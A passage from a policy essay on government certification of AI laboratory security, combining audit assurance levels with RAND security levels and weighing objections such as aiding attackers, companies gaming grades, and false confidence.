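| AAL-4, very high | Check continuously, with several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

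A government certificate would need both scales. One laboratory might claim, based on a three-week review, that it could stop leading state hacking groups (RAND's SL4). Another might claim only SL3 after testers had spent a year inside the company. The second claim would probably deserve more trust, even though it is for a lower level of security. The Larkfield certificate would combine SL3 with roughly AAL-2, since the testers worked for three months and gathered their own evidence but could have missed a well-planned deception.

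In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. The term implies more certainty than treaty verification often provides, because the evidence on compliance is often ambiguous.

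The proposal also supports several fields in the Larkfield certificate. Auditors would describe the scope of their work, explain any exclusions and record the company's objections where appropriate. A certification would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change, such as a new model version. Brundage and colleagues also cite AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, which covers the evaluator's identity, limits on its access and any restrictions on what it can publish.

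The four levels have no track record yet, so nobody knows how many more problems an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the authors work for organizations that test AI systems and could gain from greater demand for audits. The authors prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because government agencies struggle to match private salaries. But they accept that AAL-4 would probably require government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

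### Objections to a public certificate

A detailed certificate could guide attackers. The Larkfield certificate, for example, reveals that nobody tested the cloud provider and that the testers had doubts about insiders. A capable intelligence service would probably investigate both anyway, but a less capable thief might save months of work. The government could reduce the danger by giving the company 90 days to repair serious flaws before publication and by moving the most sensitive exclusions to the annex. It should then publish both the original grade and the grade after repairs. Otherwise the public would see mostly good results and could not tell which companies had started out badly. No published evidence shows how much such certificates would help thieves, so officials would have to judge the risk case by case.

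Grades could also invite evasion by companies and officials. Brundage and colleagues warn of *Goodhart's law*, where people who have to meet a target start working toward the measurement instead of its purpose. If testers always tried to steal a planted file, a company could guard that file especially well. Testers can make this harder by changing their methods and keeping them secret until the test. Officials could use "concern" to avoid a decision, and some concerns about China have stayed in the compliance report for decades. Congress could require officials to explain what evidence would resolve each concern, and to justify any concern that appeared in two certificates in a row. A pass-or-fail certificate would not prevent evasion either, because a company just below the line would have even more reason to game the test.

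The hardest objection to answer is that a certificate could create false confidence. Customers may see an official seal and never read the exclusions, and a company with a seal may become less careful about security. The 737 MAX shows that airlines and passengers can rely on an official certificate that is badly wrong, though it does not show how people would interpret a certificate of AI security. Expiry dates and prominent exclusions should help careful readers, but may do little for someone who sees only a headline that the government has certified a laboratory.

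The government could limit the damage by not issuing a logo and by certifying only protection that its testers can check. Until testers can convincingly imitate the state attackers in RAND's top two security levels, an official should write "no finding" for those levels, even if the laboratory has spent heavily on its defenses.
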